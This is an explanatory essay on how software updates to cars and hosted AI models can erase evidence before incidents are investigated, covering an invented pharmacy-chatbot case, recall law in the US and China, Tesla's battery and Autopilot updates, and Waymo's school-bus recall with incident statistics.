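# Software updates that change a system after an incident and before it is investigated

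## What an update changes and what an investigator needs

Carmakers and AI companies can change their software after customers have started to use it. Cars can get over-the-air updates, which are software changes that a maker sends to a vehicle or device through a network, without a visit to a workshop. A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's servers and that people reach through an app or a programming interface. The provider can change what runs on the servers, and the next question goes to the changed system. Most such changes have nothing to do with accidents. After an accident, though, the company can alter the software within hours, while regulators, courts and outside researchers usually start weeks or months later, so the system they examine may differ from the one that failed.

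The law provides for road vehicle safety fixes through recalls, in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and remedies it with a new part or new software. The US road safety regulator can then open a recall query to examine whether the recall was adequate. Providers of hosted models use version names and retirement dates. They give notice that a model will be retired, which is called deprecation, and stop serving it after the retirement date.

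### An invented incident

The following case is invented.

- Monday, 09:10. A customer asks the chat assistant of an online pharmacy whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The assistant, which the pharmacy has built on a hosted model, answers that she can.
- Thursday, 14:00. The customer is in hospital, and her husband sends the pharmacy a screenshot. Staff find the conversation in the log and put the same question to the assistant. On the eleventh try they get the wrong answer again.
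- Thursday, 23:30. The pharmacy rewrites the assistant's instructions and deletes an outdated drug leaflet from the collection of documents it draws on. The model's provider tightens a safety filter.
- The following Tuesday. The provider moves its customers to a newer version of the model, on a date it had planned long before.
- Day 14. The pharmacy reports the incident to a regulator.
- Day 45. An engineer working for the regulator asks the assistant the same question twenty times and gets a correct warning twenty times.

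The evidence changes on Thursday night, nine and a half hours after the discovery and more than ten days before the regulator hears of the case. Nobody has hidden anything, and the transcript of the conversation is intact, but the system that produced it is gone. The evidence changes again on Tuesday, for reasons unrelated to the customer. A third loss can happen without anyone making a decision. If the provider deletes stored requests after 30 days, the full record of what the model received will have expired before the engineer starts work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives 30 days as Anthropic's default retention period at the time.

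Prompt reporting would not have saved much evidence, because the pharmacy's patch took less than a day. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

### The layers of a deployed configuration

On Thursday night the pharmacy and the provider changed the assistant's instructions, documents and filter, but not the model. All four are part of the deployed configuration, which is everything that shapes a system's behaviour at a given moment. The layers of a car's configuration roughly correspond to those of a hosted model.

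| Layer | In a car | In a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Code and learned weights | Programs and trained networks on the car's control units | The model's weights, and the code that assembles its inputs and passes on its outputs |
| Instructions and settings | Configuration parameters, such as a braking threshold | The system prompt, the randomness setting, the computing budget per answer |
| Filters and limits | Speed caps, checks on the driver's attention | Classifiers that block certain inputs or outputs |
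| Data used in operation | Maps | Retrieved documents, memory of earlier conversations |
| Tools and connections | Remote services, other control units | Search engines, databases, ordering systems |
| Routing | Which cars receive which release | Which model answers which request |
| Hardware | Sensors and their calibration, the onboard computer | The processors that run the model |

The system prompt is the text that a developer places before every conversation. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A provider can change them by training the model further or by quantisation, which means storing them at lower precision to save money.

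A hosted model's public version name identifies at most its weights, and sometimes not even those. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a version, often dated, that is meant to stay fixed. Or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in programs that call language models, gives "gpt-4o" as an example of an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as an example of a snapshot. A program that uses an alias can start to behave differently even though nobody has edited its code. The pharmacy's program used an alias, which is how the Tuesday change reached it.

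Asking for the snapshot would have kept the weights fixed, but it would not have prevented Thursday night's change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that providers can change system prompts, retrieval, routing, classifiers, tool access and computing budgets without changing the public model name. It also notes that a company's chat app and its programming interface may behave differently, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. How far a fixed name can be trusted in practice has to be measured.

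The term in their title, "silent update", means a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the company does not publicly disclose. It does not imply bad intent. An unannounced change to a filter is silent even if the weights stay the same, whereas new weights released with a new name and release notes are not. If the pharmacy and the provider announced nothing, the Thursday patch was a silent update, despite the confidential report on day 14.

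Cars have a more formal system for naming software versions, but it has a similar gap. In Regulation No. 156, the UN (2021) counts even a change of configuration parameters as a software update. The regulation provides for an identification number for software that is relevant to type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before sale. The number has to change only if a modification to that software leads to an extension of the approval or to a new one, so a manufacturer can fix a fault within the existing approval and leave the number as it was. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions before and after each update, which an authority can ask to see. A police officer who reads the number from a crashed car therefore has less information about its software than the manufacturer does.

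### Identify, hold, run

An investigator may want to know which version of the software ran, to hold a copy of it, or to run it again under the original conditions. A company can identify the version without being able to supply a copy or rerun it, but people tend to use "preserving the version" for all three.

An investigator can learn a good deal just by identifying the version involved. If the provider's records show which snapshot the alias pointed to at 09:10 on Monday, the regulator can find out whether the tests before launch covered that snapshot and how many other customers queried it before the patch. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact model and system version. They also want developers to keep a change log for each new version so that investigators can see whether a recent update introduced the fault.

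The alias and the time of a request do not always identify the version that answered, because the provider may have been testing a candidate version on a small share of requests. An outsider also has to rely on the provider's account of which version ran. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which software or model produced a given output, would be a remedy. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) want this statement to include a timestamp and to cover the configuration, the retrieved data and the serving context as well as the model version. They list attestation among the capabilities that the field still lacks.

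But even a perfect label would not answer the engineer's main question on day 45, which is why the assistant said yes. The same limit applies to the register that manufacturers keep under Regulation No. 156, which has to contain "integrity validation data" such as hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. An investigator who has the hash of the old software can prove whether a copy is genuine, but can't rebuild the software from the hash.

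The engineer therefore needs the files. Suppose the pharmacy kept its old system prompt and the deleted leaflet, and the provider kept the weights and the filter. The engineer finds nothing about ibuprofen in the leaflet, and finds a line in the old system prompt about not alarming customers. Comparing the old prompt with the new one shows what the pharmacy changed, and so what it suspected. Both the leaflet and the prompt are plausible causes, and the engineer can't tell which was responsible by reading them. Inspecting the weights won't help either, because they are billions of numbers with no readable rule about warfarin. In a car, an engineer may be able to read a braking threshold directly from conventional code, but not the reason a trained network classified a lorry as a bridge.

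To tell whether the leaflet or the prompt contributed to the wrong answers, the engineer has to run the old configuration unchanged, then without the leaflet, then with the leaflet restored and the soothing line removed. Running an incident's recorded inputs again, on the same version or another, is called replay. If the wrong answers stop only when the leaflet is removed, the leaflet was a necessary part of the cause.

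Replay is difficult because many conditions have to match. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the result may depend on the model version, preprocessing, inference settings, random seed, retrieved data, the state of any tools, routing and provider updates. Developers can fix the seed or lower the randomness, but Abraham and Bucknall warn that such controls only reduce variation within one snapshot and do not keep that snapshot in service. The inputs may also be missing. Sidhu and colleagues note that the company deploying a system may be unable to fully monitor the context users supply, and that the memory systems of AI agents may not support a later investigation.

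The same input and system prompt will not generally produce exactly the same output each time. For this reason, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, calls for keeping the raw outputs of the incident itself. If the unpatched assistant gave the wrong answer once in twenty tries on average, the probability of getting only correct warnings in twenty tries would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would take 59 tries to bring that probability below 5%. The engineer's twenty correct answers would therefore have been weak evidence even if they had come from the original system. Because they came from the patched system, they are evidence about the patch and don't show the regulator how the assistant behaved on Monday.

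Investigators also have uneven access to evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box access to the weights and training data, grey-box access to a deployment's logs, prompts and document store, and black-box access to only inputs and outputs. In the pharmacy case, the provider, the pharmacy and the regulator would have these respective levels of access. They also rank AI evidence by how fast it disappears. Working memory on the processors disappears first, within or between requests, and the assembled input is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. Logs, document stores and agents' records are the next to disappear. Weights and training data last longest, and the provider holds them. The party that the harm reaches first therefore tends to have the worst access to the evidence that could explain it. In their invented case, a financial assistant steers clients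 towards a fraudulent product, and the regulator saves transcripts and version names before learning that the model has already changed.

### Patching and preserving

The pharmacy had good reason to patch the assistant quickly, and a regulator would probably have asked it to. Every other customer on Thursday afternoon was using the same assistant, and any of them might have been taking warfarin. A fault in shared software exposes all its users at once, and a single patch removes it for all of them.

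*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI laboratory has the fastest access to the evidence just after an incident, but also has commercial and reputational reasons to settle on an explanation quickly. It therefore proposes that the laboratory secure logs and record model versions before anyone interprets them. A patch can make one explanation seem settled. Once the pharmacy has deleted the leaflet and the wrong answers have stopped, the leaflet becomes the natural explanation, although the prompt and the filter changed on the same night.

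Some emergency measures destroy evidence directly. For assistants with a memory, CoSAI's containment options include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, where a harmful instruction may be stored. CoSAI's guidance addresses this by calling for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model weights and the state of the vector database, from which the system retrieves documents.

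The sequence works because software, unlike most evidence, can be copied before it is changed. The pharmacy could have copied its prompt and its documents at 23:00 and patched at 23:30, and the provider could have done the same with its filter. The copy harms nobody as long as customers can't reach it. For these layers, a company mostly doesn't have to choose between stopping the harm and keeping the evidence. Copying delays the patch briefly, or not at all if the company archives each version on release.

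Saving copies before an update resolves only part of the conflict between fixing a system and investigating it. A website that the assistant consulted on Monday belongs to someone else and may have changed by Thursday. Logs contain what customers wrote about their health, so keeping them longer puts customers' privacy at greater risk. Running a stored copy of the weights requires suitable hardware and the surrounding code, and providers have further objections to keeping old models available. If the copy stays with the company, the investigator also depends on the company for access. A car manufacturer's archive may hold the released software but lack the calibration and stored data of the car that crashed.

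For aircraft accidents in the United States, by contrast, the federal regulation *§ 830.10 Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* (eCFR) forbids anyone to disturb or move the wreckage until the accident investigation board takes custody. The only exceptions are to free people, to protect the wreckage from further damage or to protect the public. Anyone who has to move the wreckage must, if possible, first sketch, describe and photograph its original position and condition. The operator must also preserve the flight recorders and maintenance records.

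That rule also puts safety before evidence and relies on a record to make up for the disturbance. For software, that record could be an exact copy, which would be far better than a sketch. Apart from weather and corrosion, a wing in a field stays as it fell until someone touches it, so a ban on touching it is largely enough to preserve it. But a hosted model keeps changing unless someone intervenes, because aliases move on schedule, document stores refresh, and logs expire. Even a wrecked car may install the patch in the storage yard and lose its old software, if it has a working battery and a network connection.

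## Recall law and safety fixes sent over the air

Recall law is the opposite of the aircraft rule because it requires the manufacturer of a defective car to change it, preferably soon. The manufacturer must also file a public notice stating what was wrong, which vehicles were affected, and how it is fixing them. Whether it files this notice matters a great deal to an investigator who arrives after an over-the-air update, because the notice may be the first dated evidence that an older, faulty version existed.

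### The American process

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve car models before they go on sale. It relies on manufacturers to report safety defects, meaning faults in design, construction or performance that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. Under federal regulations (*49 C.F.R. Part 573*), a manufacturer has five working days to report a defect after it or NHTSA determines that the defect is related to safety. The first report may contain only the basic facts, but the complete report includes a chronology of the events that led the company to its conclusion. The manufacturer then writes to owners and repairs the cars at its own expense, while NHTSA checks that the recall covers every affected vehicle.

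NHTSA starts the five-day period earlier than the wording of the regulation suggests. It counts from when the manufacturer knew or should have known of the defect, citing a 1987 federal court decision in a case against General Motors. Under this interpretation, a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion that a defect exists.

If a manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can investigate. Anyone may petition it to investigate, and its staff then decide whether the evidence justifies opening a case. They begin with a preliminary evaluation, studying complaints and demanding information from the company. If they still suspect a defect, they move to an engineering analysis, which takes longer and can include tests and comparisons with other vehicles. They can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one and go to court. If cars that received the remedy keep failing,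 NHTSA can open a recall query.

Few cases reach court. In January 2021 Tesla refused to recall about 135,000 cars whose touchscreens could go dark, which also cut off the backup camera display. According to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, the company agreed to the recall a month later, after NHTSA began preparing a public hearing and a lawsuit. Tesla still maintained that the screens posed no safety threat.

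Those stages suit a mechanical part such as a brake hose, which stays the same for the year or two that engineers may spend examining it. A car's software can go through dozens of versions in that time.

### What a crash report contains

NHTSA learns of many crashes through a standing order, first issued in 2021, that requires named companies to report them. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers Level 2 systems, which can steer and brake at the same time but need a driver who pays constant attention, and automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

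A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of first learning of it if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash is serious if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle is towed away, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

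The report form has a field for the version of the automation, but the order describes the entry as a trade name "or other designator", so a company could apparently enter a marketing name that covers many different releases. The order also requires a company to send an updated report when it has new information for certain fields. These include the vehicle's identification number, the damage and the narrative, but not the software version.

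Companies can claim business confidentiality for three fields, which may keep them from the public: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed the system. A company has to justify its claim, and NHTSA still receives the full entries. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that these redactions can remove critical details. When the version is redacted, anyone outside the agency who wants to compare crashes before and after an update may have to guess it from the date. The order also does not require a company to keep a copy of the software that was running.

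### The battery petition

On 21 April 2019 a parked Tesla caught fire in a Shanghai garage, and three weeks later another caught fire in Hong Kong. Each had finished a fast charge to 96% a little over an hour earlier. On 15 May, three days after the Hong Kong fire, Tesla released an over-the-air update for older Model S cars that capped the battery's voltage if the car had a history of heavy fast charging. The cap reduced usable charge, and affected owners typically reported losing 25 to 30 miles of range.

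That September, Edward Chen, a lawyer for one of the owners, petitioned NHTSA to investigate. He alleged that Tesla was using updates "to mask and cover-up a potentially widespread and dangerous issue" with its batteries. According to NHTSA's case-opening summary (2019), he also argued that Tesla should have notified the agency and carried out a recall.

According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), Tesla described the voltage cap as a precaution while it continued to investigate the fires in China. The company had not found a root cause, but it had identified a potential concern with small short circuits inside battery cells that the car's diagnostics could miss. It told NHTSA that the changes improved the health, longevity and safety of the batteries.

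Tesla kept changing the cars' software throughout the case. It had already restored some of the lost voltage in August 2019. In November and December it sent out a new detector for weak short circuits, then restored more voltage. By August 2021, about 80% of the capped cars had their full voltage back. NHTSA therefore had to work out the history largely from Tesla's own data, which showed that the company had installed the capping software in 61,781 American cars and that the cap had taken effect in about 2,062 of them. Of 52 owners who complained of lost range after the updates, 30 had a capped car. The other 22 had lost range for another reason or mistakenly thought they had lost it, and only the logs could show which cars were capped.

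NHTSA denied the petition in September 2021. It found that the three fires Chen cited from outside China did not fit the pattern and two of them had not started in the battery. It knew of no fires linked to fast charging in the United States, and of none anywhere since May 2019. An investigation was therefore unlikely to end in a recall order.

Tesla also sent the update in May 2019, the date in that last finding. Three fires occurred in China and Hong Kong within 48 days, followed by none in more than two years, which is roughly what one would expect if the update fixed a real defect. The fires could also have been a chance cluster of rare accidents, and NHTSA had a separate reason to expect fewer in the United States. China had only about 6% as many of these cars as the United States, yet it had 51% more cars that did at least 80% of their charging on fast chargers. Still, if the absence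 of incidents after a fix counts against opening an investigation, a manufacturer whose fix works is less likely to be investigated for the fault. The denial did not establish whether Tesla had concealed anything, and NHTSA kept the right to act on new information.

In a footnote to the denial, published in the Federal Register on 5 October 2021, NHTSA wrote that it "expects" any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a dangerous defect to file a recall report with the agency. A week later, NHTSA applied the same principle to Tesla in stronger terms.

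### The emergency-light update

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles stopped on highways. Transport Topics reported that the evaluation covered 765,000 cars and a dozen crashes, which had injured 17 people and killed one. In late September, Tesla sent certain models an update that let them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark and respond by alerting the driver and changing speed. Cars that received the update no longer ran the software that NHTSA was investigating.

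NHTSA (2021) told Tesla in a letter of 12 October that a manufacturer that issues an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk "is required to timely file" a recall notice with the agency. This legal duty applies only if the update addresses such a defect. Tesla's position was that Autopilot could not drive the car by itself and that the driver had to be ready to intervene at all times. On that view, poor detection of emergency lights at night could be a limit of a driver aid, and better detection an improvement to the product. If the poor detection was a dangerous defect, Tesla had to file a recall notice. The update alone does not show which it was, since companies also improve features that were never unsafe.

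NHTSA made eight requests. The first was for a chronology of the events and internal studies that led to the update, including the incidents that motivated it. This request also covered the dates and identifiers of every release, even those in "shadow mode", where software runs in a car without controlling it. NHTSA also asked which cars had received the update, why Tesla had chosen them, and why some cars could not accept it. It asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. The other requests concerned agreements with owners and the test version of Tesla's more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software.

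In one of its eight requests, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation would have changed if the update had been running in the car. This is a good way to find out whether an update addresses the fault, because one that would have prevented most of the crashes looks much more like a remedy for a defect than a new feature. But NHTSA left the analysis to Tesla and did not request a copy of the earlier software, which it could have used to try to check Tesla's answer.

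Tesla had until 1 November to reply. If it didn't, it could face civil penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day, to a maximum of almost $115 million. In a separate order, NHTSA demanded details of the nondisclosure agreements that Tesla had required drivers testing Full Self-Driving to sign, since these might discourage them from reporting safety problems.

Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that with every over-the-air update, carmakers now risked NHTSA calling it a "stealth recall" weeks later. Tesla, which had closed its media relations department, did not comment in the first press reports, and NHTSA's letter allowed it to claim confidentiality for its answers. No court ruled on whether the September update should have been a recall. The wider investigation continued, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two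 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention, again by over-the-air update.

### China's rules against concealment

Chinese regulators have adopted rules that reflect Chen's suspicion. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists four categories of update.

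| Purpose or effect of the update | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the authorities first |
| Changes the main technical parameters | Obtain a product change permit, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

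The market regulator evaluates the filings and inspects update methods, which it says is meant to prevent manufacturers from concealing defects or evading responsibility. In August 2025 it published draft rules that would expressly forbid companies to use updates to hide defects, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. The February notice contains no penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a company that fails to file a recall plan and then ignores an order to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for a carmaker. A halt to sales would cost far more, and the risk of one gives a manufacturer a strong reason to describe a repair as an improvement.

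In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled SU7 cars after the regulator found that their highway assistance might give insufficient warning in extreme situations. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the recall covered 116,887 cars and that Xiaomi was sending the fix over the air. In 2021, Tesla had sent a similar improvement to Autopilot to American cars without a recall notice.

A more detailed national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Requirements of implementation of motor vehicle products recall* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It is recommended rather than compulsory. It divides over-the-air updates into recalls, which remove defects, and "technical service activities", which cover all other updates. A manufacturer that adds a function or improves performance has to assess the risk first and report any defect it finds. As in the United States, the manufacturer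 first judges what counts as a defect, but it also has to file technical service updates before releasing them. If the regulator later doubts the classification, it already has a dated filing to check, whereas NHTSA in 2021 had to write to Tesla for the dates and identifiers.

A recall filing lists the affected control units' software versions before and after the update. Manufacturers also upload logs showing when each car received the update, which version it had before, and whether the installation succeeded. The State Administration for Market Regulation reviews these logs to check that the recall followed the plan. The logs could also show whether a crashed car received the fix before or after the crash.

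The authorities may even hold some of the code. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) describes an exemption, in the rules on sending car data abroad, for the source code of over-the-air packages that a company has already filed with the market regulator for a recall. This would be the code for the fix, though, and an investigator of an earlier crash needs the code that the fix replaced. The filed code helps with that only when the fix itself is faulty and a later version replaces it.

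In August 2026 four Chinese ministries began a year-long quality campaign. Manufacturers must audit themselves, including their software updates, and file recall plans for any defects they find, according to Reuters' *China launches year-long auto quality drive, mandates defect recalls* (2026). The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026), citing the trade site CnEVPost, adds that carmakers may not alter technical parameters over the air once inspectors have sealed test samples. Violations can lead to suspension from the catalogue of approved products. Without the ban, a car could pass inspection in one configuration and reach customers in another. The ban protects test samples as the aircraft rule protects wreckage, but it does not cover cars that have crashed.

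China also publishes figures on over-the-air recalls. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that manufacturers there carried out 13 of 190 recalls over the air in 2025, or about 7%. They covered 1.756 million vehicles, more than a quarter of all vehicles recalled. The average over-the-air recall involved about 135,000 vehicles, nearly five times the average for other recalls. One plausible reason is that manufacturers install the same software across several models and years. The figures exclude defects that a company repaired without calling the repair a recall, so they are a lower bound on the number of safety fixes sent over the air.

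### The argument over the word

Carmakers have objected to calling an over-the-air fix a recall. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word anachronistic in 2023. Most drivers take a recall to mean a trip to the workshop, but an owner who receives an update may only have to press a button. People who read a headline about two million recalled cars may also think those cars are off the road.

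Their more serious argument is about speed. Some owners take months to bring a car in for a recall repair and others never do, whereas an update can reach much of a fleet within days, which may save lives. Tesla introduced its voltage cap three days after the second fire, before the company knew the cause. If every such precaution counted as an admission of a defect, and so required letters to owners and risked lawsuits, cautious lawyers might advise a company to wait for proof.

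American law lets a manufacturer release a quick fix and still meet its recall duties. The deadline for the recall report depends on when the company knew of the defect, whether or not a remedy is ready, so the company can send the fix on Monday and the report on Thursday. The objection that reporting delays fixes is stronger in China, where manufacturers must file before release and need a permit for changes to autonomous driving functions.

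The word "recall" also has a legal meaning that does not depend on how the repair reaches the car. A recall lets owners check that their car has the remedy, warns prospective buyers, and leaves a dated public record of the defect and the fix. For example, the Chinese carmaker NIO issued a recall notice in February 2026, as reported by gmt8press. The notice has a recall number and covers 246,229 cars of three models, built between 16 March 2018 and 16 January 2023. A software fault could briefly turn their instrument and central screens black, and the remedy is version Aspen 3.5.6, Alder 2.1.0 or higher.

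Years later, someone investigating a crash in one of those cars could learn from the notice that the manufacturer had acknowledged the fault, and which versions fixed it. A release note reading "improved display stability" would include neither fact. The investigator would still need to get the version running at the time of the crash from the car or the company. Regulators could perhaps call such fixes "safety updates" instead of "recalls" without much loss, as long as manufacturers still had to file the same report.

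## Incident records before and after a software fix

A recall notice for a software fault gives the faulty versions and the dates on which the manufacturer replaced them, so readers can count incidents before and after the fix. This count is often the only evidence about the old version that people outside the company can gather, since no car runs it any more. If the incidents stop, the old software was probably at fault, and if they continue, the fix may have missed the cause. The detailed record of school-bus violations by driverless cars in Austin, Texas, shows how both inferences can be wrong.

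### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after seeing media reports. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

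The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review footage from its bus cameras. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The footage showed 19 violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

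Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to one of the company's own updates. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused the fault until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September.

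On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The rollout ran from 5 to 17 November. On 5 November Waymo also wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since that assurance. In one of the 19, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

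The five November violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the lawyers suggested. All five happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. The date of an incident during a rollout does not show which version a car was running, and only Waymo knew which cars had the update. In its recall report, Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established.

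The first violation that clearly came after the fix happened on 1 December. The bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it, according to a district letter quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had already emailed the company on 24 November to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

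Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, 23 days after it finished updating the cars. It owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify and no repairs left to make. The company believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

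The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. One of these dates may be wrong, since 13 December was a Saturday.

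### The remote worker's answer

The recall report does not mention the cause of the 12 January violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was heading east on a street in Austin when a westbound school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance service, whose staff advise cars in unclear situations. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the bus, and a car behind it followed.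 Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

On the bus's camera, this would have looked very much like the fault that Waymo had fixed, because in both cases the car stops, waits, and then goes while the stop arm is still out. But the recalled software moved off because it calculated that the car was obstructing the bus, whereas this car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. Only Waymo's records could distinguish the two. A district that counts violations from video has to count both together, so its total would include violations that followed a person's wrong answer even if the November fix had worked perfectly.

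The wrong answer does not fully clear the software, because Waymo designed the car to ask that question and act on the reply, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. NHTSA's investigation was also broad enough to include the worker. Its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), defined the system under investigation as the software, hardware, data and any related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to automated driving.

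### Violations per school week

The district's lawyers calculated that Waymo was averaging 1.5 violations a week, which is roughly 19 violations divided by the 13 weeks from 19 August to 14 November. The period after the fix, from 17 November to 6 March, also had about 13 school weeks, leaving out one week for Thanksgiving and two for Christmas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August, so six came after the fix. These were the five already described and apparently one for an incident on 14 January that the NTSB report mentions.

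| Period | School weeks | Violations | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 to 16 January 2026 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 19 January to 6 March 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole period after the fix | 13 | 6 | 0.5 |

Over the whole period the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds, and chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large. If nothing had changed, each of the 25 violations would have been equally likely to occur in either 13-week period, and the probability of six or fewer occurring in the second would be about 0.7%.

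A count that stopped on 16 January would have led to a different conclusion, that the fix might have done nothing. Six of the 19 school weeks up to then came after the fix, so if it had no effect, each violation had a 6/19 chance of falling in those weeks. The probability of six or fewer violations after the fix is then about 28%. The district and local reporters were publishing these counts in mid-January because a violation had just happened. A count that ends right after an incident tends to overstate the rate, since it includes the incident and omits the quiet weeks that may follow.

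The choice of starting point can also make a fix look more effective than it was. Waymo's engineers looked into the problem in October because the rate of such events had risen. Companies usually issue fixes after incidents have become more frequent, and such increases are partly due to chance, so incidents will often become rarer even if the fix does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

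The table also suggests that the improvement came in mid-January, two months after the fix. All six later violations fell in the first six of the 13 weeks, which would happen only about 1% of the time if they were scattered at random. A pattern spotted after looking at the data deserves less weight than that figure implies, but several things could explain an improvement in January. Waymo had collected data on Austin's buses in December, and it could have retrained its remote workers after the mistake on 12 January. Its cars also routinely receive the latest release, so by March they had probably moved through several versions since the one that fixed the fault. A low count in March is therefore weak evidence about the version installed in November.

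#### Missing mileage

Incidents per week are a poor measure of whether the software improved, because the risk arises when a car meets a stopped school bus, and the number of such meetings depends on how many cars Waymo runs, where, and at what time of day. If Waymo had doubled its driving near Austin's buses over the winter, the 68% fall in weekly incidents would have been an 84% fall in incidents per meeting. If it had kept its cars away from bus routes in the early morning, the weekly count could have fallen without any improvement in the software.

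Waymo restricted its cars in this way for a different fault, which could lead them to enter closed construction zones on freeways. It limited freeway driving while it was still working on the software, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. A drop in such incidents during the restriction would not be evidence that the software had improved.

In an information request on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which version it was running at each incident, in enough detail to capture software and hardware updates. It also asked for the versions before and after each relevant change, and whether and when Waymo had withdrawn the unmodified system. With complete answers, the agency could calculate an incident rate per encounter for each version, which would replace the arithmetic above. No such figures are public, so the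 public cannot make the same calculation.

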